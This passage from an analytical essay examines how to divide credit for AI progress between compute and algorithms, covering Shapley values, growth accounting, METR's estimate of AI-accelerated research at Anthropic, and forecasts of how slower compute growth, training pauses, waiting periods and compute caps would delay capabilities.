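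The threshold is no firmer than the 9%. The slope of 6.5 comes from a regression across models, which credits compute with part of the gain from better methods. The slope within model families, converted to index points, is only about 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, well above the value of 1 used here. These choices move the threshold a long way:

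| Return to research | Index points per 2.7-fold rise in effective compute | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 1.9 | 6.5 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 1.6 | 4.0 | 15% |

The last row uses the 6× yearly gain that Ho and colleagues derived from the slope within families, so its two inputs are at least consistent with each other. The result is again 15%, partly by luck. The second row would put the 9% estimate just above the threshold.

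The average since early 2025 may also understate the recent effect. Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic models, this implies at least a doubling of researchers' total output if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This also shows that compute still limits AI labour, because the chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

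AI models did less well on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speed-up, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on the March 2026 record, and The Decoder reports that their contributions were small. The models found cheap improvements quickly, but spending beyond a few thousand dollars produced almost no further gains.

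The most important evidence came after the paper, in November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained on its version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. That doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the two models are less than about five index points apart, the reports are accurate, and research as a whole sped up as much as individual work.

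Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with research and puts the overall speed-up between 1.3× and 3×. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

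If capability grew 1.9 times as fast while compute kept growing about 4× a year, algorithmic progress would have to rise from about 3.5× to almost 40× a year. Some of the acceleration probably comes from longer answers and from training on the kinds of tasks benchmarks measure. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a feedback loop could speed up coding and optimisation, which are easy to check, without speeding up broader abilities. Still, if METR is even roughly right, the assumption that labour is no constraint no longer holds at Anthropic.

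### When better algorithms need more compute

AI researchers could produce a stream of better algorithms and still run short of compute to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model, in which $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T.$$

Better algorithms raise capability only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ alone to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising $T$ alone to 1,000 brings capability to 100,000, and raising $A$ to 1,000 as well brings it to 1 million. The better algorithms therefore multiply capability by 10 once compute has grown.

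In the model, growth in compute can also look like algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers already have algorithms far ahead of their compute, so that $C = T^2$, and compute $T$ then grows 4× a year while nobody discovers any new algorithms. An analyst who assumes the usual product $C = A \cdot T$ would calculate algorithmic efficiency as $C/T$, which equals $T$, and conclude that algorithms had improved 4× a year.

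This is an extreme case, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute. If the same is true of future improvements, automated research on a fixed stock of chips will eventually stall.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute gave them a reason to look for such methods and the hardware to test them. With a fixed compute budget, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as many academic laboratories do, and might have found more of them. If so, the past dependence on scale reflects what researchers were looking for, and a compute slowdown would slow progress less than the extreme model implies. Steady progress at fixed scale in the speedrun supports this a little, although it saves only a modest number of FLOP each year.

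Forethought thinks past algorithmic progress is ambiguous evidence about how fast research would advance on fixed compute. If many past gains came from growing compute, progress should be slower without that growth. But larger compute budgets may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so past progress at smaller scales may be a poor guide to how much remains to be found at today's scale.

### Faster progress in 2025 with little more training compute

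AI progress in 2025 is hard to explain with the models above. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6× a year. The largest training runs grew much faster but didn't produce clearly better models. Yet Epoch AI found strong evidence that capability progress accelerated in three of the four measures it examined.

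Growth in experimental compute explains only part of this. OpenAI's projected R&D spending rose 1.8× in 2025, and chips improve about 1.3× a year in operations per dollar, so its R&D compute grew perhaps 2.3×. With $\lambda/\beta = 0.9$, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that this growth would produce an algorithmic gain of about 2.2×. Training compute grew 1.6×, so effective compute would have grown about 3.5×, compared with 14× in a normal year, and progress should have slowed by more than half.

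The ideas model describes an average over several years, so one unusual year doesn't refute it. Discoveries can arrive at any time, and the discovery of reasoning training opened up a kind of training on which companies had spent very little. By one estimate, developers increased the compute they used for it tenfold every four months, which barely affected their total training compute at first. Models also used more compute to answer. Epoch AI thinks improved data explains the gains of that period better than scale-dependent methods do, since the advantage of those methods appears only as training compute grows.

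Such a burst is hard to sustain without more compute. Once post-training takes up a large part of the training budget, tripling post-training nearly triples the whole budget. Epoch AI expected companies to reach that point within about a year and then return to larger training runs.

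## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

If a new method works better at large scale, part of the gain appears only when developers have both the method and the compute. No experiment can determine how to divide that part between the two. Anyone who gives a single percentage, such as "compute accounts for 70% of progress," has chosen a rule for dividing it, often without saying so.

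### One gain, several percentages

Suppose researchers test an old and a new method, each with little compute and with much compute, and get these capabilities:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0 | 4 |
| New method | 1 | 7 |

Together, the two changes raise capability by 7 units. More compute alone adds 4 units and the new method alone adds 1. The remaining 2 units are the interaction, which appears only when both change.

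One way to divide the gain is to treat one factor as changing before the other. If compute grows first, it gets credit for 4 of the 7 units, or 57%, and the method gets the other 3. If the method changes first, it gets only 1 unit and compute gets 6, or 86%. Whichever factor changes last gets credit for the whole interaction. Dividing the gain this way makes sense if developers scaled up an old method and then replaced it. In AI, both factors usually improve every year, so the order is arbitrary.

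The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. For two factors the average is simple:

$$\text{compute} = \tfrac12(4-0) + \tfrac12(7-1) = 5, \qquad \text{method} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(7-4) = 2.$$

The Shapley value gives compute 71% of the credit and the method 29%. The shares always add up to 100%, and each factor gets half of the interaction. This equal split is a fair convention rather than a fact about AI, and the shares also depend on how finely one divides the factors. If an analyst lists parameters and training data separately instead of compute, and the interaction appears only when all three factors change, the Shapley value splits the 2 units of interaction three ways. The combined share of parameters and data then rises to 76%, even though the models are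 the same.

Log shares, like the 56% for a year of 4× compute and 3× better algorithms, run into the same problem. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit with the old method, and "much" compute is 10,000 times "little". At little compute, the new method adds 1 unit, a 10× gain, so compute's log share is 4/5, or 80%. At much compute, the method adds 3 units, a 1,000× gain, so compute's share is 4/7, or 57%. The 80% figure leaves out the interaction, since 10,000× from compute and 10× from the method account for only 5 of the 7 units. The 57% figure credits all of the interaction to the method. Log shares are unambiguous only if the method's gain is the same at every scale.

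### The yardstick can create or remove the interaction

The size of the interaction depends on how we measure capability. The S-shaped curve from earlier, with a slope of 1, converts the four capabilities into benchmark scores. On a benchmark of difficulty 1, more compute raises the old method's score from 27% to 95% and the new method's from 50% to nearly 100%. Compute now gets credit for 94% of the total gain if it changes first and only 68% if it changes second, reversing the original pattern. Either improvement alone closes much of the gap to 100%, so the two together raise the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

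The scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a real two-by-two table. Take $10^{16}$ FLOP as little compute and $10^{20}$ as much, which extends the curves well beyond the experiments:

| Yardstick | Compute's share if changed first | If changed second | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the irreducible level | 71% | 74% | 73% |
| Logarithm of that loss | 59% | 82% | 71% |

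Compute and algorithms barely interact here if we measure progress in plain loss, so the order in which we add them hardly matters, but they interact strongly if we measure percentage reductions in the same loss. The two measures give similar Shapley shares in this case, though they needn't in others. People who disagree about whether compute and algorithms "really" interact may therefore be disagreeing about units.

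### When one factor causes the other

All these rules treat compute and the method as if each could be changed without affecting the other. But to find the causal effect of either one, we have to estimate what would have happened if it hadn't changed, including any effect on the other.

Suppose researchers found the new method only because they had a lot of compute for experiments. Without the compute, they would have had neither, and capability would have stayed at 0, so compute gets credit for all 7 units. Now suppose instead that investors paid for the compute only because the method looked promising. Without the method, capability would again have stayed at 0, so the method gets credit for all 7.

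| What caused what | Lost without the compute | Lost without the method | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither caused the other | 6 units (86%) | 3 units (43%) | 129% |
| Compute led to the method | 7 units (100%) | 3 units (43%) | 143% |
| The method attracted the compute | 6 units (86%) | 7 units (100%) | 186% |
| Both | 7 units (100%) | 7 units (100%) | 200% |

Both causal links can hold if they operate at different times. Some early growth in compute makes a discovery possible, and the discovery then attracts the money for much more compute. In that case, none of the progress would have happened without both the compute and the method. Their shares of the credit add up to more than 100% because removing either one eliminates the same progress, which is therefore counted twice.

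Even without a causal link, the shares in the first row add up to 129%, because removing either factor also removes their interaction. Getting shares that sum to 100% requires an accounting rule such as Shapley's, which doesn't answer the causal question.

The links may also be partial. If researchers would have found the method anyway with probability $p$, the expected loss from removing the compute is $7-p$ units, or between 86% and 100% of the gain. If the compute would have come anyway with probability $q$, the expected loss from removing the method is $7-4q$ units, or between 43% and 100%. In this example, the method's credit depends far more on the causal question than compute's does, because most of the gain the method could cause would come through growth in compute.

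*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which reports the experiment with yearly recipes and corpora described earlier, makes such a claim. It argues that better recipes mattered mainly because they made more compute usable. If so, scaling without them would have lost much of its benefit, and the 3.7× efficiency gain greatly understates their value.

### The Shapley shares of 2024

Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value in their 2024 paper to divide the credit for progress in language models. They used their regression with a time term to predict each model's perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$. They then divided the fall in perplexity between pairs of models among four factors: more parameters, more training data, and more efficient use of each. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the 24 orders in which the four factors can change.

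The table below combines the two kinds of scaling into one total and the two kinds of efficiency into another, because the regression can't reliably separate the two kinds of efficiency. As before, better data counts as algorithmic improvement.

| Earlier model | Later model | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
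| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

In the row from the LSTM to the transformer, compute gets 79% of the credit, all of it for extra parameters. This looks wrong, because the transformer was the most important new architecture of the period. The split arises because the algorithmic part of the regression depends only on publication date, so the row compares the effect of two average years of progress with that of a larger model. With the published coefficients, two years reduce the penalty for finite data by 7% and the penalty for finite model size by less than 1%, regardless of which architectures were invented in that time. Any further advantage of the transformer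 is either missing from the predictions or makes scaling look more effective than it was.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution separately, using the extra term described earlier. Its gain of 7.2× is about 20% of the 22,000× total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. They add that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their own total to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. The two results probably differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage grows strongly with compute, while Ho and colleagues estimate that it barely changes, from 6.6× at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2× at $10^{25}$.

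The same paper also divides the credit a second way. Algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 while training compute grew about a million-fold, which gives algorithms a log share of 42%, higher than in any row of the Shapley table. The log share compares two average trends in compute, whereas the Shapley table compares particular models and measures progress in perplexity, so neither result is a correction of the other.

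In the Shapley table, the algorithmic share falls from 41% for the earliest pair to between 5% and 13% for pairs that start with the 2018 transformer. Epoch AI links the fall to the faster growth of compute from about 2018. The fall can't reflect a slowdown in algorithmic progress, because the regression assumes a constant rate. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change in a given year, they found slightly faster algorithmic progress afterwards for every year they tried, although only the change at the start of 2017 was pronounced.

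Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since said that the fall after the transformer isn't robust and doesn't deserve much weight. By 2025 Ho informally estimated the software share at about 50%, partly because he included improvements made after pretraining. The Shapley table is therefore best read as describing pretraining up to 2021, under one formula.

The split was more even in image classification. According to Epoch AI's summary, an earlier Shapley analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The algorithmic share varied between 25% and 70%, so the choice of models mattered there too.

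### Newer attributions

Mertens and colleagues published several attributions in February 2026 that answer different questions. One is a Shapley decomposition of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all 809 models. Compute explains 32% of the variation, differences between developers 14%, and progress shared by all developers only a few percent, while 47% remains unexplained. Shared progress gets a small share partly because many of the models came out at about the same time, and it can't explain differences between those models. Its small share therefore doesn't mean that it contributed little to the rise in scores over the years.

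Another attribution follows the best model over time, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The table also compares two small models with similar scores. All contributions are in log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds them.

| Contribution | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
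| Unexplained, specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for 116% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did much worse in the regression than a typical OpenAI model with so much compute. A percentage would be meaningless for the two small models, because compute fell about 50-fold, better methods made up for it, and the total to divide is close to zero. Both columns come from the same regression, so "scale drives progress" can be a fair summary for the best models and "algorithms drive progress" for the model that reaches a given level with the least compute.

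The 116% depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, based on a website's estimates for models whose developers don't publish the figures. Epoch AI estimated that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would reach only $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Taking the middle of both ranges and assuming a quarter of full speed gives about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

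With that figure and the same regression slope, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, or about 76% of the total, and GPT-4.5's unexplained shortfall shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.3. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, scaling was still the largest contributor at the frontier. That conclusion seems safe for non-reasoning models up to early 2025, but the claim that compute explains more than the whole improvement does not. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute such models use to answer.

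*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that each year of model progress reduced the time people needed for tasks by about 8.3%. It attributes 4.8 percentage points of this to growth in training compute and counts the remaining 3.5 as algorithmic. The paper gives compute's share as 56% in one place and 58% in another. Its own numbers support 58%, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The estimated effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the estimate. Even if the total were known exactly, a 95% interval for compute's share would run from roughly −50% to 170%.

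The Shapley rule can also divide software progress in the experiment with yearly recipes and corpora. With progress measured in logarithms, the rule attributes 72% to data and 28% to the recipe, while comparing their separate gains gives 66% and 34%. The shares differ because the interaction is negative, and splitting it equally subtracts the same amount from both gains, which lowers the smaller contributor's share.

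### The residual in growth accounting

Economists have divided credit in this way for much longer, treating the Solow residual as growth in productivity. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces the history of the method, which owes its standard form to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. Solow assumed that output $Q$ depends on capital $K$, labour $L$ and a productivity factor $A$:

$$Q = A\,F(K, L).$$

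Writing $g$ for growth rates, this gives

$$g_A = g_Q - s_K\,g_K - s_L\,g_L.$$

The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ should measure how strongly output responds to each input. Economists can't observe that directly, so they use the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. This works if firms pay each input what it adds to output.

In the US private business sector, output grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1996, capital services 3.7% and labour input 1.4%. Capital has a weight of about 0.35, so it accounts for 1.3 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.9. The remaining 1.2 points are productivity growth, about 35% of the total. But the same 1.2 points make up 52% of growth in output per person, so even here productivity's share depends on which measure of growth is used.

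Hulten quotes the economist Moses Abramovitz, who called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". The residual contains the innovation that economists want to measure, along with measurement errors, omitted inputs and the effects of a wrong formula. Random errors might cancel out, but critics of the productivity statistics argue that these errors are systematic.

The AI version replaces output with capability and the inputs with training compute, and its remainder is just as mixed. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge objects to calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" because the name suggests that we know what it contains.

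AI researchers lack the income shares that economists use to weight inputs, so they take the weight for compute from a scaling law or a regression.

Solow's formula also assumes that better technology raises output by the same proportion whatever the amounts of labour and capital. Hulten calls this a strong assumption that can bias the result. For AI, the corresponding assumption is that an algorithmic gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the transformer contradicts this, because its advantage grows with scale.

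Growth accounting also has the causal problem. A new technology can make factories more profitable, so firms build more of them, and the accounts attribute the resulting growth to capital. The arithmetic can be correct and still be a poor estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

### A checklist for attributions

A reader needs six details to interpret an attribution. The last two columns give them for the 2024 Shapley table and for the frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues.

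| Detail | What to look for | Ho and colleagues (2024) | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | The unit of progress | Perplexity | Log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score |
| Boundary | What counts as compute, and what falls into the remainder | Parameters and training tokens are compute; better data is algorithmic | $6ND$ is compute; better data and teacher models are not |
| Reference method | The older method that the comparison starts from | The methods of the earlier model in each pair | Meta's methods for Llama 2 |
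| Compute range | The lowest and highest amounts | Different for every pair | About $10^{24}$ FLOP to a doubtful $4 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Rule | How the interaction is divided | Shapley average over four factors | A formula without interactions on this yardstick |
| Counterfactual | Whether one factor could have changed without the other | Assumes that it could | Assumes that it could |

For the two-by-two example, a complete statement would be that compute accounts for 71% of the gain on this capability scale under the Shapley rule, when compute grows 10,000-fold and the new method replaces the old one, if neither change caused the other.

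## Forecasting benchmark progress when compute growth changes

Rules such as the Shapley value divide credit for past progress between compute and algorithms without establishing cause and effect. If growth in compute slows, however, forecasters have to estimate how much algorithmic progress would slow as a result, and that estimate can change a forecast by years.

### Three models of one slowdown

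Take the year from the worked example again, with compute growing 4× and algorithms improving 3×. Suppose that compute growth then falls to 2× a year and stays there. Let $\varphi$ be the share of algorithmic growth that follows compute. If compute grows by a factor of $c$ a year, effective compute grows at a logarithmic rate of

$$\ln c + \ln 3\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,\frac{\ln c}{\ln 4}\right].$$

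At $c = 4$ this comes to $\ln 12 = 2.48$ for every value of $\varphi$, so years of steady growth can't show which value is right. At $c = 2$ the models separate:

1. Compute's own contribution falls from 1.39 to 0.69, whatever $\varphi$ is.
2. If algorithms are independent of compute ($\varphi = 0$), they still contribute 1.10. The total is 1.79, or 72% of the former rate.
3. If half of algorithmic growth follows compute, one half stays at 0.55 and the other falls to 0.27. The total is 1.52, or 61%.
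4. If all of it follows compute, algorithms contribute 0.55. The total is 1.24, or 50%.

A milestone that was $T$ years away at the old pace is now $T/s$ years away, where $s$ is the new rate as a fraction of the old one. For a concrete case, take a benchmark on which the best model scores 10% today and would have reached 90% in four years. (On the capability scale used above, its slope would be about 2.6.)

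| Algorithmic growth that follows compute | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Score after four years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 6× | 73% | 5.5 |
| Half | 2.3× | 4.6× | 62% | 6.6 |
| All | 1.7× | 3.5× | 50% | 8.0 |

The delay is therefore between one and a half and four years. If the slowdown starts only after two years, half of the needed progress has already been made and the delays are half as long, so distant milestones are delayed most.

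The choice of model hardly matters for a mild slowdown. If compute growth falls only to 3× a year, the three models give 4.5, 4.8 and 5.0 years. If compute stops growing altogether, they give 9 years, 18 years and never. ("Never" is too strong, since in a fuller model of research the algorithms would slow down gradually.)

In the projection by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker described earlier, $\varphi$ is 1. In their variant with human researchers, halving compute growth slows algorithmic progress by about 30%, which corresponds to a $\varphi$ of roughly 0.6. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems a sensible starting point, but nobody has measured $\varphi$.

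### Which compute numbers a forecast needs

"Compute" in this formula covers both training compute and experimental compute, which could grow at different rates. A forecaster who expects AI systems to do much of the research also needs a third quantity, the capacity to run them. The best public statistics cover chips rather than any of these three quantities.

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

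Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock of chips people own has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Sales add to this stock, so if sales grow 2.5× a year, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Its growth seems to be approaching that rate already. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the stock's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6× over the latest year.

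Li's main figure, 4.6×, is the one-year growth in the number of AI agents the world's chips could run at once. The index behind it assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1× and two reasons to expect slower growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the next upgrade should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput.

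| Quantity | Growth per year | Use in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Direct input |
| Experimental compute | No regular figures | Direct input |
| Agent-running capacity, to mid-2026 | 4.6× | AI research labour, longer answers |
| Installed chips, to mid-2026 | 2.6× | Ceiling on all uses together |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Future growth of the ceiling |

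Training compute has been growing about twice as fast as the stock of chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models trained since 2018, in which compute grew 1.7× a year from more chips, 1.5× from longer training runs and 1.4× from faster chips, for a total of about 3.6× a year. The 5× estimate covers a different period. Run length will probably stop growing first. If a four-month run became 1.5 times longer each year, it would reach a full year in under three years, and its methods would be out of date by the time it finished. Without longer runs, the other two factors would give only 2.4× a year.

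Companies can also delay a slowdown in the growth of training compute by moving chips from research to final training runs. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. If the total grew 2× a year and final runs kept growing 4×, their share would reach 80% after three years, leaving at most 20% for experiments. A forecaster who watched only training runs would see no slowdown during those years, even though the compute used to develop new methods would be shrinking as a share of the total and, in the third year, in absolute terms.

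Spending may soon limit compute growth. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before. All of them except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in. Heffernan cites an estimate that a dollar buys 49% more AI computing power each year. At that rate, quadrupling annual compute purchases in twelve months would take 2.7 times the spending, raising the five companies' annualized total from about $0.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Doubling purchases would take only a third more spending, or about $1.2 trillion. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion for 2027, so purchases seem likely to grow by much closer to 2× than 4×.

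Planned power capacity also suggests that compute growth will slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency is tracking 93 large AI sites whose capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach 50 when they are finished. If that takes until 2030, their power will grow about 1.3× a year. If chips also become 1.34× as energy-efficient each year, the sites' computing power will grow about 1.8× a year. Developers will start other sites too, but these may be delayed by transmission lines, which can take several times as long to build as the power plants they connect.

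None of this limits the size of a single company's training run. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown, so the leading companies are still concentrating more of the world's chips in one place. The example's fall to 2× a year is plausible for the world's compute within a few years, but it would probably come later for the largest training runs.

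### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

Anthropic recently provided a test case for these forecasting models when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In its model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

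The estimate assumes that Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments during those six weeks and that the run starting in January uses whatever they find. If chips also keep arriving on schedule, by spring Anthropic has about the same methods and hardware as it would have had without the delay. It permanently loses only the six weeks of help its researchers would have had from the new model.

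Losing 2.5 days out of 42 means that research runs about 6% slower for six weeks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough estimate of 9% more research productivity per point on the capabilities index, so a 6% slowdown is the effect of working with a model less than one point weaker. A newly pretrained model should add more than one point. If it added five, the same arithmetic would give a loss of about two weeks. A loss of 2 to 3 days therefore looks low, unless further post-training of the existing models closes most of the gap in the meantime.

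The other weak point is the schedule. A six-week delay pushes every later model back by six weeks if Anthropic has to finish each training run before starting the next on the same cluster, but it doesn't move later models if each run starts when a new data center opens. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic used the delay to shift staff towards security and monitoring, where they fixed over 18,000 issues. If some of those staff came from capabilities research, then that research did slow down, and the delay's true effect is larger.

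A rule that slows the research itself has a larger effect in the same model. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
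| Wait of 60–90 days for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, based on the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got delays to superintelligence of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. A repeated wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because each generation of models arrives later and then helps with the next one later. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't longer still because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of results come from the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

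*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes leaving training alone, because delaying it creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which improvements accumulate unused and the next run gets all of them at once. The AI Futures Project's estimate follows the same logic. But this logic applies to a run that starts late. Slower growth in compute is not as harmless to progress, because after years of it the company doesn't have the larger cluster that it would still have after a delay.

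### Caps on training runs

Governments might slow compute growth on purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. As Forethought describes the plan, no training run could exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs today. The research restrictions are needed because better methods would undermine the cap. The plan assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

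Forethought objects that this rate probably wouldn't hold under a compute cap, because part of the measured 3× came from larger training runs. In the first version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, methods improved 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold when compute was held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Forethought converts these totals to doubling times of 7 and 13 months.

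Both rates are probably too high. Forethought spreads the gains over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, but Epoch AI's rate of 2.23× a year for nearly the same total implies about twelve years. Over twelve years, a 155-fold gain is about 1.5× a year, and most of that gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The next table shows how long better methods would take to make up for a hundredfold shortfall in compute, so that a run at the cap performs as well as a $10^{26}$ FLOP run using today's methods.

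| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Years to make up 100× |
|---|---|---|
| 16× | Catching up with existing models | 1.7 |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 2.0 |
| 3× | Standard pretraining estimate | 4.2 |
| 1.9× | Constant compute, Forethought's conversion | 7.2 |
| 1.5× | Constant compute, spread over twelve years | 11 |

So scale-dependence could make a cap last more than twice as long as its designers expect, which weakens the case for restricting research. (Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", as Forethought quotes them.) But the two slowest rates cover only pretraining, and they come from runs a million times smaller than the cap. Better data and reinforcement learning might still bring fast progress at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers have also trained models above the cap already, and unless the agreement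 restricts distillation, they could use those models to train capped ones. In that case, the first row of the table may apply.

### How soon smaller developers catch up

The same calculation applies to a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute as to one under a compute cap. Working alone, it gains little from methods that help mainly at large scale, so reaching today's frontier could take well over the four years calculated from the standard rate. In practice, followers also learn from the leader, which is why the catch-up rates are so high.

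ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The gap in compute gives a rough check on these estimates. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. If both countries used equally good methods, this sevenfold gap would amount to nine or ten months of progress at 12× a year, which falls between ChinaTalk's two figures. However, national totals are a crude proxy for the size of training runs.

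For the same reason, a one-time halving of its compute sets a leader back by only $\ln 2/\ln 12$ of a year, or a little over three months. ChinaTalk adds that if US companies released their models six months later, followers would also have to wait six months for new models to learn from, so the true gap might barely change. But if the best methods need large runs, a leader that gives up compute also loses some of the benefit of those methods, so three months is an underestimate.

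### Slowing research while compute grows

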